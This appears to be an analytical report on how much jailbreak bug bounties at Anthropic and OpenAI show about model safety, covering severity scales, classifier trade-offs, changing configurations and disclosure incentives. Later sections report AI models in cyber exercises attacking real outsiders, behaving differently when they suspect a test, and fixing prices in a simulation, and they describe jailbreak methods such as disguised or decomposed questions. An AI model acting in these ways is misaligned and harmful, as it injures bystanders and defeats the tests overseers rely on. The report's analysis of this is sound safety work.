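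Another objection is that severity falls as rival models become more capable. Suppose a jailbreak of one company's model gives attackers help they can't get elsewhere, and graders rate it critical. Six months later, a competitor releases a model that gives the same help to anyone who asks. The jailbreak's capability gain drops to zero, and so does its rating, even though attackers now have more help.

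Whether that is a fault depends on what the rating is for. If officials are deciding whether to withdraw the first model, the lower rating is right, since attackers could switch to the competitor. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technique that provides no entirely new ability can still count as severe under the draft scale if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that an attack needs.

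The lower rating misleads people who use it to judge whether the public is safer than a year ago. Every company's jailbreaks could become less severe on the scale while attacks became easier to carry out. A company could avoid this by publishing two ratings, one against the tools available today and one against those available on a fixed date. It should also exclude from the comparison any help that a rival's model gives only after someone jailbreaks it. Otherwise, two companies could each excuse their own weak safeguards by pointing to the other's.

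### From "no universal jailbreak" to "no critical jailbreak"

Anthropic now uses the scale to report its results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, says the company had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". It adds that this was still true of Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, has almost the same sentence.

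The September claim about Fable 5.1 differs from the June claim about Fable 5, which was that a bounty had produced no universal jailbreak. The Fable 5.1 card describes a critical jailbreak as one that is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a lot of help. A universal jailbreak that took a specialist months to develop would have contradicted the June claim, but it might not contradict the September one. So the new standard is usually easier to meet, although graders could use their discretion to rate a narrow jailbreak as critical.

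The September claim is also broader because it seems to cover everything Anthropic knew from any source, which for Fable 5 includes most of a summer of public use. The June result covered only what bounty participants had found in about 1,000 hours, mostly on a different model. But the September claim doesn't include a number of hours, so readers can't use it to calculate an upper limit on how often testers would succeed. It could also be true with any number of jailbreaks rated high or medium. The number of jailbreaks in each severity band would be more informative, but the card's section on robustness does not give it.

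One of the outside tests shows how much a jailbreak count depends on the rules. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. It reported 11 candidate jailbreaks, and Anthropic then reviewed the transcripts.

| What counts as a break | Number |
|---|---|
| Every candidate the testers reported | 11 |
| Candidates other than permitted repair work | 10 |
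| Cases that ended in a working exploit, with help from a second, weaker model | 4 |
| Working exploits from Fable 5.1 alone | 0 |

Anthropic said that in the ten remaining cases Fable 5.1 had given only help that its policy allows, and that the weaker model had supplied the critical parts of the four exploits. It expected that weaker models would do about as well without Fable 5.1. If so, Fable 5.1 added almost no capability and the low count is fair. Anthropic could have checked this by giving the same four tasks to the weaker model alone, but the card reports only the expectation.

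Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in 74 hours. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a rate as high as one every 25 hours, so the result is weak evidence by itself. Two other tests had similar results. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers to none of 100 harmful questions and to two of 100 questions that could serve either attackers or defenders.

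These counts are harder to compare with the ones for Fable 5 because Anthropic now allows searches for flaws in source code, and the number of jailbreaks can fall simply because a company allows more. Gray Swan's attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify known flaws, and in some cases to write inputs that demonstrated them, but Anthropic did not count this as a failure because the policy now permits it. In June, a similar result had led to the model's withdrawal.

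Anthropic handled its own automated test better. It removed two tasks, added seven and changed the model that checks for cheating, any of which could have altered the success rate. It then ran the new version on older models too, with eight runs for each, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. That comparison is sound because both models faced the same test, but the new figures can't be compared with those from June. It is less clear how far the result applies to real attacks. At the launch of Fable 5, SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* quoted Anthropic's warning that the tasks were "mostly simple and not representative of real cyber usage".

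Two models with equally robust safeguards can also pose different risks. With safeguards off, the model behind Fable 5.1 produced a working Firefox exploit in 98.0% of trials, up from 88.4% for its predecessor, so someone who got past the safeguards would gain more than before. Anthropic acknowledged this and kept a wide safety margin, so the classifiers still block some harmless requests.

With Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, Anthropic narrowed what the classifiers block. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new version blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is true, the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless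 ones.

However, Anthropic has now compared Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.1 with Fable 5. Small losses in robustness can build up along such a chain. If each comparison could miss a 20% rise in the success rate of attacks, two could together miss a 44% rise (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). Testing each new version directly against Fable 5 would prevent this, but it would not show whether Fable 5 was robust enough to serve as the standard, especially for stronger models.

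## What a jailbreak bounty leaves untested

Even when a developer grades bounty reports carefully, the reports cover only the system that testers attacked and the kind of failure the developer offered to pay for. The public may use a system with different settings, and several of the most serious failures of 2026 did not involve a jailbreak.

### A prototype too strict to release

Anthropic's 2024 prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on the Claude.ai chat service. It also took a lot of computing power to run, because Sharma and colleagues built both of its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they were protecting. They used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku for a later version focused on chemical weapons. That version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7% more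 computing power.

The same costing method gives a rough figure for the prototype. An average exchange had about 19,320 tokens (words or word fragments) of input and 610 of output, and the two classifiers read all 19,930 between them. At Anthropic's prices at the time, Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, while Haiku cost $0.80 per million read. The added cost is therefore

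(19,930 × classifier's reading price) ÷ (19,320 × $3 + 610 × $15)

The classifiers add 24% to the cost of an exchange if they are Haiku models, which matches the published figure, and 89% if they are Sonnet models. The prototype probably nearly doubled the cost.

| System | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing cost | Attacks by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 prototype | About 44% | Roughly 89% (estimate) | Over 3,000 hours, no universal jailbreak |
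| Improved version, same weapons topics | 1.74% | Lower than the prototype's | Replayed prompts only |
| Chemical weapons version | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 23.7% | Automated attacks in the paper |
| Production design, January 2026 | 0.05% | About 1% | 1,736 hours, no universal jailbreak |

Strictness makes a null result easier to get. A system that refused every request would survive any bounty, and a merely strict one benefits because a universal jailbreak has to work on every question. Suppose a typical technique gets past the classifiers on 60% of questions, and success on one question is independent of success on the others. Its chance of passing all ten is

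0.6¹⁰ = 0.6%

If the developer loosens the classifiers so that the technique works on 80% of questions, the chance that it works on all ten rises to 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Testers would need to try about 165 such techniques on the strict system to expect one universal jailbreak, but about nine on the looser one. A technique that works on one question often works on others, so the real difference is probably smaller.

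A system can have a low average refusal rate and still refuse many harmless questions on the subject that testers attack. The chemical weapons version wrongly refused 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general exam, but 26% of those from a graduate-level set. A developer that reports a null result should therefore publish the refusal rate for harmless questions in the same field.

Better classifiers can make a system harder to jailbreak while also reducing refusals. The production design refuses very little, and its testers also found no universal jailbreak. The public contest of February 2025 is harder to interpret, because Anthropic did not give the refusal rate of the updated system that participants broke within a week. Looser classifiers may explain part of the difference from 2024, as may the new questions and the larger crowd.

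### One product and five questions

OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 bounty covered the model only in the Codex Desktop app and asked testers to get it to answer five biology questions. A model can behave differently in another product because a developer may give it different instructions, tools and filters.

Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 was less safe through the API without standing instructions than on Claude.ai, where the company adds its own. Through the API, 5.3% of the model's responses to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 0.5% on Claude.ai. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, it responded appropriately 60% of the time through the API and 94% of the time on Claude.ai. These tests left out the classifiers that protect the released model, so the gap may be smaller for real users.

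Asking only five questions makes a universal jailbreak easier to achieve. A technique that succeeds on 80% of questions has a 33% chance of succeeding on all five, compared with 11% for all ten. Failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore stronger evidence with five questions than with ten, in that respect. But five questions cover less of the subject, and the result may not apply to a sixth. Sharma and colleagues recommended choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

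OpenAI ended testing of GPT‑5.5 on 27 July 2026 and continued with GPT‑5.6. From then on, a new jailbreak for GPT‑5.5 no longer qualified for that programme's reward, even if many people still used the model.

### The August 2026 change to Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5, its classifiers blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model. According to Constantin (2026) in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, harmless requests also triggered the classifiers, and some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. In August, Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier that reduced these blocks by about 85%. The company had rewritten the list of permitted and forbidden content with advice from experts, then retrained the classifier on new examples.

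Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Its announcement reports no attempt to jailbreak the new, looser biology setting. The bounty before Fable 5's release had covered only cybersecurity. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with what it called the same biological safeguards, and the robustness tests in its system card are again about cybersecurity.

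Someone may still have done so. Anthropic's standing bounty covers biology questions on its latest model, but participants cannot discuss their findings without permission. FAR.AI's tests of Fable 5 included biological attacks, which the model withstood. Those tests are evidence about the new setting only if they were run after the change.

A retest would be useful because the change may make disguised questions more effective. When the classifiers blocked nearly all biology, an attacker gained little by making a weapons question look like ordinary medicine. The new classifier has to tell the two apart, and Anthropic acknowledged that sophisticated attackers know how to pass off dangerous work as research. Disguised questions were also among the most successful attacks in the 2024 bounty.

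The company still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. If the requests it now permits are mostly about symptoms and lab results, an attacker may have gained almost nothing.

### When a result expires

Fable's safeguards changed often during 2026.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 11 June | It changes the safeguard against using the model to develop rival AI systems |
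| 1 July | It restores access with a new cybersecurity classifier |
| 7 August | It announces the looser biology classifier |
| 1 September | It releases Fable 5.1, which may search source code for flaws |
| 9 November | It releases Fable 5.2, which blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 |

Fable 5 was publicly available with its original cybersecurity safeguards for only about three days. In the June system card, Anthropic called its results for harmful requests a "point-in-time snapshot" because it updates instructions and classifiers separately from the model.

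A bounty result is best treated as evidence about a single configuration, consisting of the model, its classifiers and their thresholds, the product's instructions and tools, and the access rules. It should no longer count as evidence once the developer changes any of these in a way that could help an attacker.

A null result from a bounty should still hold after some changes to the system. If a developer lowers the blocking threshold of an otherwise unchanged classifier, for example, the system still blocks everything it blocked before. The result may not hold if the developer retrains the classifier, because the new version may miss attacks that the old one caught.

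A new model behind the same classifiers can also change the risk. Attacks that get past classifiers often make the model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. A more capable model might lose less accuracy, so a jailbreak that was nearly useless on one model could be dangerous on the next. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* attributes the robustness of the whole system mainly to the classifiers. If so, results should carry over between models to some extent, as Anthropic assumed when its June testers attacked Opus 4.8.

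The configuration also includes the model that answers blocked requests. Anthropic now sends Fable 5's blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5, while Fable 5.1's blocked cybersecurity requests still go to the older Opus 4.8. With safeguards off, Opus 5 produced a working Firefox exploit in 52% of trials, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Sending blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 could therefore help attackers even if nobody got past the classifiers.

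Developers may object to running a bounty after every change, and the delay is a bigger problem than the money. At the 2024 rate of $20 an hour, 1,000 hours of testing for each of the six configurations in the table would cost about $120,000, which is manageable. The delay matters most when a change repairs a flaw that attackers are already using. A developer could make that kind of repair immediately and retest afterwards, but run the test first when a change would loosen any safeguard.

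### Harm that nobody asked for

Even an up-to-date bounty would not have tested for the failures that Anthropic disclosed from July 2026 onwards, in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected.

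Anthropic examined four incidents. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, then downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after failing to abort its task.

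These models failed by attacking people outside the exercise, though no one had jailbroken them. The evaluators had asked for a cyberattack and, as is usual in such tests, had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards. In a jailbreak bounty, a tester who saw a model attack a bystander during a permitted task would probably not have earned a bounty for reporting it.

Anthropic's other tests missed the problem as well. At launch, Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low. It later wrote that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents, because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

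The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in July. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, according to an institute statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). The project's developer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). As in Anthropic's incidents, the models had internet access and no filters against cyber misuse.

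The rate of this behaviour varied widely. It occurred in 8% of the institute's runs, so about 35 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 records in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found six such runs, or one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester would need about 70,000 runs for the same chance. The models and tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that the design of the exercise matters more than the number of runs.

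Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, so evidence that those classifiers are hard to defeat is also some evidence about unprompted cyberattacks. It is less useful for other kinds of misconduct. In a business simulation, Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices even though it had earlier described price fixing as unethical, and a cybersecurity classifier is not designed to catch that. Partners with access to Mythos 5 also use it without Fable 5's classifiers.

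### Models that recognise a test

A test can mislead if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often showed signs of recognising an evaluation but did not always mention this in its written reasoning.

The incidents show how hard such behaviour is to interpret. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured finishing the task.

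Bounty testers' prompts often look like tests. A model that is more careful when a prompt looks like a test would refuse testers more often than ordinary users, so the bounty would overstate its safety. The effect on separate classifiers is probably small, since they only score text for harm. A bounty is therefore better evidence about classifiers than about how the model behaves when prompts don't look like tests.

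### Stolen models and harmless pieces

An attacker can avoid the safeguards altogether by stealing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights could run the model without any classifiers. If bribing an employee is cheaper than finding a jailbreak, the attacker only has to pay the bribe, even if a large bounty remains unclaimed. Running such a large model takes expensive hardware, so the danger comes mainly from governments and well-funded groups.

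An attacker can also combine answers that are individually harmless. Trajectory Labs did this when it tested Fable 5.1, whose safeguards blocked requests that revealed the overall aim. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 added little in that test, but the method could matter more if the permitted answers contained something other models couldn't provide.

A calculation by Sharma and colleagues shows how much this could weaken the protection. They imagined a weapon that takes 50 steps to make, all of which must succeed. With an unprotected model, an attacker has a 95% chance of completing each step. With the safeguards, the attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and a partial one otherwise, and a partial answer gives only a 50% chance. The average chance per step is

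0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77%

Over 50 steps, the safeguards reduce the chance of success by a factor of (0.95 ÷ 0.77)⁵⁰, or about 36,000. Sharma and colleagues' simulation gave a typical reduction of about 100,000. But suppose 40 of the steps need only information that the model gives to anyone. The safeguards then affect only the other ten, and the factor falls to (0.95 ÷ 0.77)¹⁰, or about eight. The researchers presented their mathematical model as an illustration, and real steps are neither equally hard nor independent. Still, a bounty that uses only forbidden questions cannot show how many steps an attacker could complete without asking a forbidden question.

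### Paying for other kinds of flaw

Companies have offered prizes for flaws other than jailbreaks. In 2021, Twitter ran a bounty for bias in the algorithm that cropped pictures for previews. It published the code, asked entrants to demonstrate a harm, and had judges score the entries on a published scale. Bogdan Kulynych won the top prize of $3,500 by altering computer-generated faces and showing that the algorithm tended to favour those that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Anyone could repeat the comparison without hurting anybody.

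OpenAI ran a broader contest in August 2025, offering $500,000 in prizes for previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights anyone can download. These flaws included deception, sabotage and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Judges considered how severe, widespread and new each flaw was, and whether they could reproduce it. Entrants could run the model on their own computers as often as they liked, which made rare behaviour easier to find. A company can't offer that freedom if it wants to keep a model's weights secret.

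OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty pays at most $7,500 for reports of abuse and safety risks, less than a sixth of what the company pays for a biology jailbreak. A tester who can look for either has a financial reason to choose the jailbreak, unless the other flaws are much easier to find.

### Which dangers can carry a prize

A developer can offer a prize for a flaw only if testers can safely demonstrate it and judges can safely grade it. Jailbreaks meet these conditions fairly well, partly because the developer can choose suitable questions, such as those in the 2024 bounty, which were not themselves hazardous to share. Other dangers are harder to test with a bounty because they don't meet these conditions as easily.

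| Danger | Can a tester demonstrate it? | Can judges grade it? | Is it safe to demonstrate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak | Yes, with a conversation | Yes, with a scoring sheet | Yes, with suitable questions |
| Biased decisions | Yes, by comparing similar cases | Partly, as people disagree about harm | Usually |
| Unprompted attack on outsiders | Only if the tester can set it off | Partly, as the tester may have encouraged it | Only on an isolated network |
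| Different behaviour under test | Rarely, as the tester needs a comparison with normal use | With difficulty | Usually |
| Theft of weights | Yes, by proving access | Yes | Only if the tester stops before copying them |
| Harm from harmless answers | Yes, by completing a task | Only by comparison with other tools | Yes, with a harmless substitute task |

A prize for unprompted attacks could require a tester to build an isolated exercise in which the model, without being told to, attacks a forbidden target in at least three of ten runs. Anthropic built a similar exercise after the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, so it would almost always meet that condition. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each took such an action in about 30% of runs, so a tester would have about a 62% chance of winning with either. If a model misbehaved in only 1% of runs, the chance would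 be about one in 9,000, but a model with that rate could still cause a lot of harm if millions of people used it.

Running the demonstration in a simulation for safety also makes it less convincing. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about predicting what they would do on the real internet. A more realistic exercise would be better evidence but could put people at risk if the isolation failed.

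A developer could instead pay outsiders to design exercises that it runs itself. It could reward any exercise in which Mythos 5, which is known to misbehave, attacks a forbidden target, and later run the best ones on unreleased models. Judges would have a clear result to grade, and the designers would not need access to the new model. Anthropic has published the full record of the PyPI incident, so designers have a real case to start from.

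## Whether outsiders can trust the reported result

The public usually learns the result of a bug bounty from the developer, which wants to release the model. In most jailbreak bounties, one company chooses the testers, writes the questions the model should refuse, sets the pass mark, grades the answers and decides what to publish. A favourable result may still be true, but outsiders have few ways to check it.

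### One company in every role

The judge's discretion affects the reported result most in borderline cases. In the public contest of February 2025, Anthropic ruled one winner's jailbreak universal and another's borderline. Another judge could reasonably have reported two universal jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four winners $25,000 more in total than the two prizes it had promised, so it did not use its discretion to save money.

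Outsiders would also struggle to notice grading errors. The public knows about the errors in this contest only because Anthropic looked for them and published what it found. The automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run, and it regraded the two participants who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

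Testers who disagree with a ruling can rarely complain in public, because their non-disclosure agreements usually cover the evidence. OpenAI's agreement for its GPT‑5 bounty would stop a tester from publishing even the fact that a submission was rejected. Anthropic is itself allowed to publish anything that testers in its standing programme submit.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) warns of conflicts of interest when companies select their own evaluators. It quotes a statement by civil society groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body: "Companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework." It also reports, from informal conversations, a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's staff helps people get into its programmes.

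A developer has reasons to judge submissions fairly. If it dismisses a real jailbreak, the flaw remains after release, when strangers may find it and a government may react, as in June 2026. But that may never happen, whereas a delayed launch costs money immediately.

### What silence means

Suppose 100 developers each have a new system, and 50 of the systems have a serious flaw. Half of the developers in each group run a bounty in secret, with 60% detection power. Testers find the flaw in 15 systems, and those developers keep quiet. The other 35 announce a null result. Outsiders now see 65 silent developers, of whom 40 have flawed systems:

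(15 + 25) ÷ 65 = 62%

That is only a little worse than the 50% they started with. If a developer withholds a bad result, outsiders can't distinguish it from the 50 that never ran a bounty.

If all the developers that run bounties announced them beforehand and gave a date for the results, everyone could work out that the 15 still silent after that date were the ones whose testers had found something. Those developers would gain nothing by hiding the result, so they might as well publish it along with the repair. In practice, silence is harder to interpret, because a company may be busy or still fixing the flaw.

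In this example, the 35 favourable reports are equally reliable whether or not the bounties were secret. Ten of those systems are flawed, or 29%. Favourable reports lose their value when a developer can run several bounties on the same system and publish only the best result. A flawed system has a 40% chance of surviving one bounty, but its chance of surviving at least one of three is

1 − 0.6³ = 78%

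For a reader who starts from even odds, a favourable report then leaves a 44% chance that the system is flawed. With ten secret bounties, that chance is almost 50%, so readers learn almost nothing from the report. The calculation assumes that the bounties succeed or fail independently, and it resembles the one for repeating a bounty until there is a quiet period.

A developer can get a similar effect from a single bounty by choosing the measure of success after seeing the results. If testers found several serious jailbreaks but no universal one, the developer can report that they found no universal jailbreak. It can instead report how many hours testers needed if they found a universal one with great difficulty. Readers can allow for this only if they know which measure the developer had planned to report.

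The February 2025 contest comes closest to meeting these conditions. Anthropic promised to announce any successes and the general results, and did so three days after the contest closed, even though participants had broken the system. Publishing an unfavourable result gives outsiders somewhat more reason to trust a company's favourable ones. Anthropic's 2024 call contained no such promise, although the company later published a full account of that programme too.

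### The published record

The table shows what the two companies have published about their programmes. "None found" means that a search turned up no results.

| Programme | Testers | Hours | Attempts | Valid finds | Payments | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | 405 invited, 183 active | About 4,720 | 113 reports | 85 reports, none universal | $95,000 | New version, tested on old prompts |
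| Anthropic, public contest, February 2025 | 339 passed at least one question | About 3,700 | Over 300,000 chat interactions | Four complete successes, one clearly universal | $55,000 | None during the contest |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Not given | Not given | Not given | "A small number", with other red teaming | Not given | Available for all, details withheld |
| Anthropic, production classifiers, public summary of January 2026 | Not given | Over 1,700 | 198,000 | One high-risk, none universal | Not given | Not given for that find |
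| Anthropic, Fable 5, June 2026 | Not given | About 1,000 for the public part | About 100,000 public, 2,000 private | Two task-specific, none universal | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI, four biology programmes, 2025–26 | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

Outsiders don't know whether anyone has won OpenAI's main biology prize. Nine months after testing of GPT‑5 began, the company's page for that bounty still listed no outcome. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward without publishing results from earlier rounds. It may have reported an outcome in a system card, and it may have fixed many flaws without announcing it. But based on the records the search found, the public cannot use these programmes as evidence for or against the safety of OpenAI's models.

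Anthropic has published much more, but its fullest account is of a prototype it considered too strict to release. For Fable 5, a far more capable model, it didn't report how many people took part or how much they were paid. It voluntarily disclosed several weaknesses in the result, and its system card quotes the UK AI Security Institute's less favourable findings. Those disclosures make it less likely that the company was hiding something worse, but they don't replace the missing numbers.

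The results of the May 2025 programme are harder to trace. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) ends with a note that announces the participants' move to a new bounty but gives no results. Anthropic may have published some of the figures eight months later in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which reports four universal jailbreaks of older classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that testers attacked in May.

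Those four do not appear in the public summary of that research. Anthropic wrote there that a bounty on its first classifiers, probably the February contest, had found one universal jailbreak. Both documents may be accurate, but someone who read only the summary would think the older classifiers had held up better than they did.

Outside reviewers can compare what companies disclose and point out missing numbers, but they can't supply those numbers. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they were.

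### What needs to stay secret

Companies have good reasons to keep some findings confidential. Attackers can use a published jailbreak immediately, while the developer may need days or months to fix the vulnerability. The same jailbreak may also work on another company's model. In biology, the test questions and correct answers can themselves be dangerous.

Those reasons don't cover everything companies withhold. Anthropic said the full version of its 2025 safeguards report had more detail on three kinds of sensitive material: information that could help attackers, proprietary information and preliminary analyses. Only the first clearly concerns public safety.

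| Fact | What an attacker could gain | When a developer could release it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of success and grading rules | Little, if the questions stay secret | Before testing |
| Number of testers, hours, attempts and payments | A rough idea of how much effort failed | When the programme ends |
| Number of jailbreaks at each level of severity | A hint that an unrepaired flaw exists | After repair, or by a fixed deadline |
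| General kind of technique | Some help in looking for similar flaws | After repair, with advice from specialists |
| Questions, scoring sheets and working prompts | Possibly a great deal | Only to vetted judges and affected developers |

Anthropic's 2025 contest shows that most of this is practical. Within days, Anthropic published the participation figures, the general kinds of technique that worked and the scale of its grading errors, and it soon added the winners' names. It has also said it will track how many people are active in its bounty, so it should be able to publish that number with little extra work.

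Without a fixed deadline, a developer could delay publication for as long as any flaw remained. If a repair takes longer than expected, the developer could still publish the number of testers and hours on time and explain why it is withholding the number of jailbreaks.

### Rules that cannot move

OpenAI's calls state exactly how many questions a prompt must answer, though the company has been less good at publishing results. Anthropic's 2024 call didn't give a number. For Fable 5, Anthropic defined a universal technique as one that worked on "most or all" hacking tasks, which left it unclear whether one that worked on just over half would count.

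A developer can commit to its rules in advance without revealing dangerous questions. Before testing starts, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing the questions and scoring sheets. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and altering the file changes the string. A vetted judge who later received the file could recompute the hash and confirm that the developer had not changed anything. The judge would still have to decide whether the questions were good.

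Rigid rules can exclude a serious finding that nobody anticipated, and testers can learn to satisfy a scoring sheet without getting useful answers from the model. A developer could pay for unexpected findings at its discretion, as long as it also reports the result under the original rules.

An independent judge would deal with the conflict of interest more directly. Ozment proposed one for software rewards, and the AI Security Institute ruled on appeals in Gray Swan's 2025 competition. The judge would not need to read every report. In Anthropic's 2024 programme, for example, a judge could have focused on the nine reports that passed more than six questions, since those were the most likely to change the headline result.

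To check the rest, the judge could regrade a random sample of rejected answers. If all 60 answers in a sample had been graded correctly, the rate of wrongful rejection would be at most about 5%, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

Few people have the expertise and clearance to judge answers about weapons, and someone has to pay them. A judge hired by the developer may hope for more work from it. Officials may distrust a reviewer the developer chose, even an unpaid one, as one official distrusted Katie Moussouris in the Fable 5 dispute. A panel would be more convincing if several companies funded it and no single company could dismiss it.

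### Government testers

Governments can avoid some of these problems by testing models themselves. On 30 June 2026, after the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It will assign technical staff to work with the testers and provide computing power. It also promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response for testing.

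This would let a government check a bounty result against its own. If bounty testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours but officials found one in two days, the government would know that the bounty had been weak. The public would know only if somebody published the comparison, which Anthropic has not promised to do. Anthropic relayed the Commerce Department testers' praise for Fable 5's safeguards without including the results.

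The commitments are also voluntary. They apply to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and the post doesn't explain who decides which models qualify. Anthropic wants a common voluntary standard for the industry, and says the eventual rules should be part of strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

A government that uses a company's models, or is in a legal dispute with the company, may not be a neutral judge. Testing by more than one country would help, and the British institute already publishes some of its findings. If two governments reached different results, outsiders would at least know there was something to investigate.

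### Protection for uninvited researchers

Longpre and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to test models without a company's invitation. Companies' terms of service usually prohibit jailbreaking, so a researcher who tries it risks losing an account or facing a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the accounts of an artist who studied copying by its image generator, which can cost the user hundreds of dollars.

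Researchers have proposed two protections for outsiders who test AI models. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. Universities or non-profit organisations could vouch for researchers, or the company could offer a transparent way to appeal suspensions.

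Longpre and colleagues argue that legal protection for researchers would not shield criminals who claim to be researchers, because it depends on what people do, which others can judge afterwards. Someone who broke the rules or the law would not qualify. The company should not be the only judge of this. When the paper was written, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. Protecting researchers from account suspension is harder, because a company has to tell a researcher from an attacker while the account is still active.

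A company's promise also can't protect anyone from prosecution. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but Longpre and colleagues thought protection from criminal law might need legislation.

OpenAI broadened its own safe harbour to include research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. A year later, other companies seemed slow to adopt it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time, compared with 90% for attacks that extract a model. The sample included many makers of apps and data tools, and developers of the underlying models were more likely to explain which AI flaws they would accept reports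 of.

A safe harbour protects people who test models they can already access, so when a bounty covers an unreleased model, they can check the developer's claim only after release. The developer still has a reason to be careful, because later testing makes an exaggerated claim more likely to be exposed.

### Sending reports to more than one place

If only the developer receives a report, it can leave the report out of its count without anyone else noticing. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers publish the reports or share them with competitors. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and a researcher whose jailbreak worked on several companies' models might have to fill in a separate form for each company.

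One proposal is a single form with six required fields, which a researcher can send to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once. The form builds on 2025 work by Longpre and others, and accepts reports of any kind of flaw, including those that have not yet harmed anyone. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes a related system in which organisations subscribe to topics, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report about one of its models.

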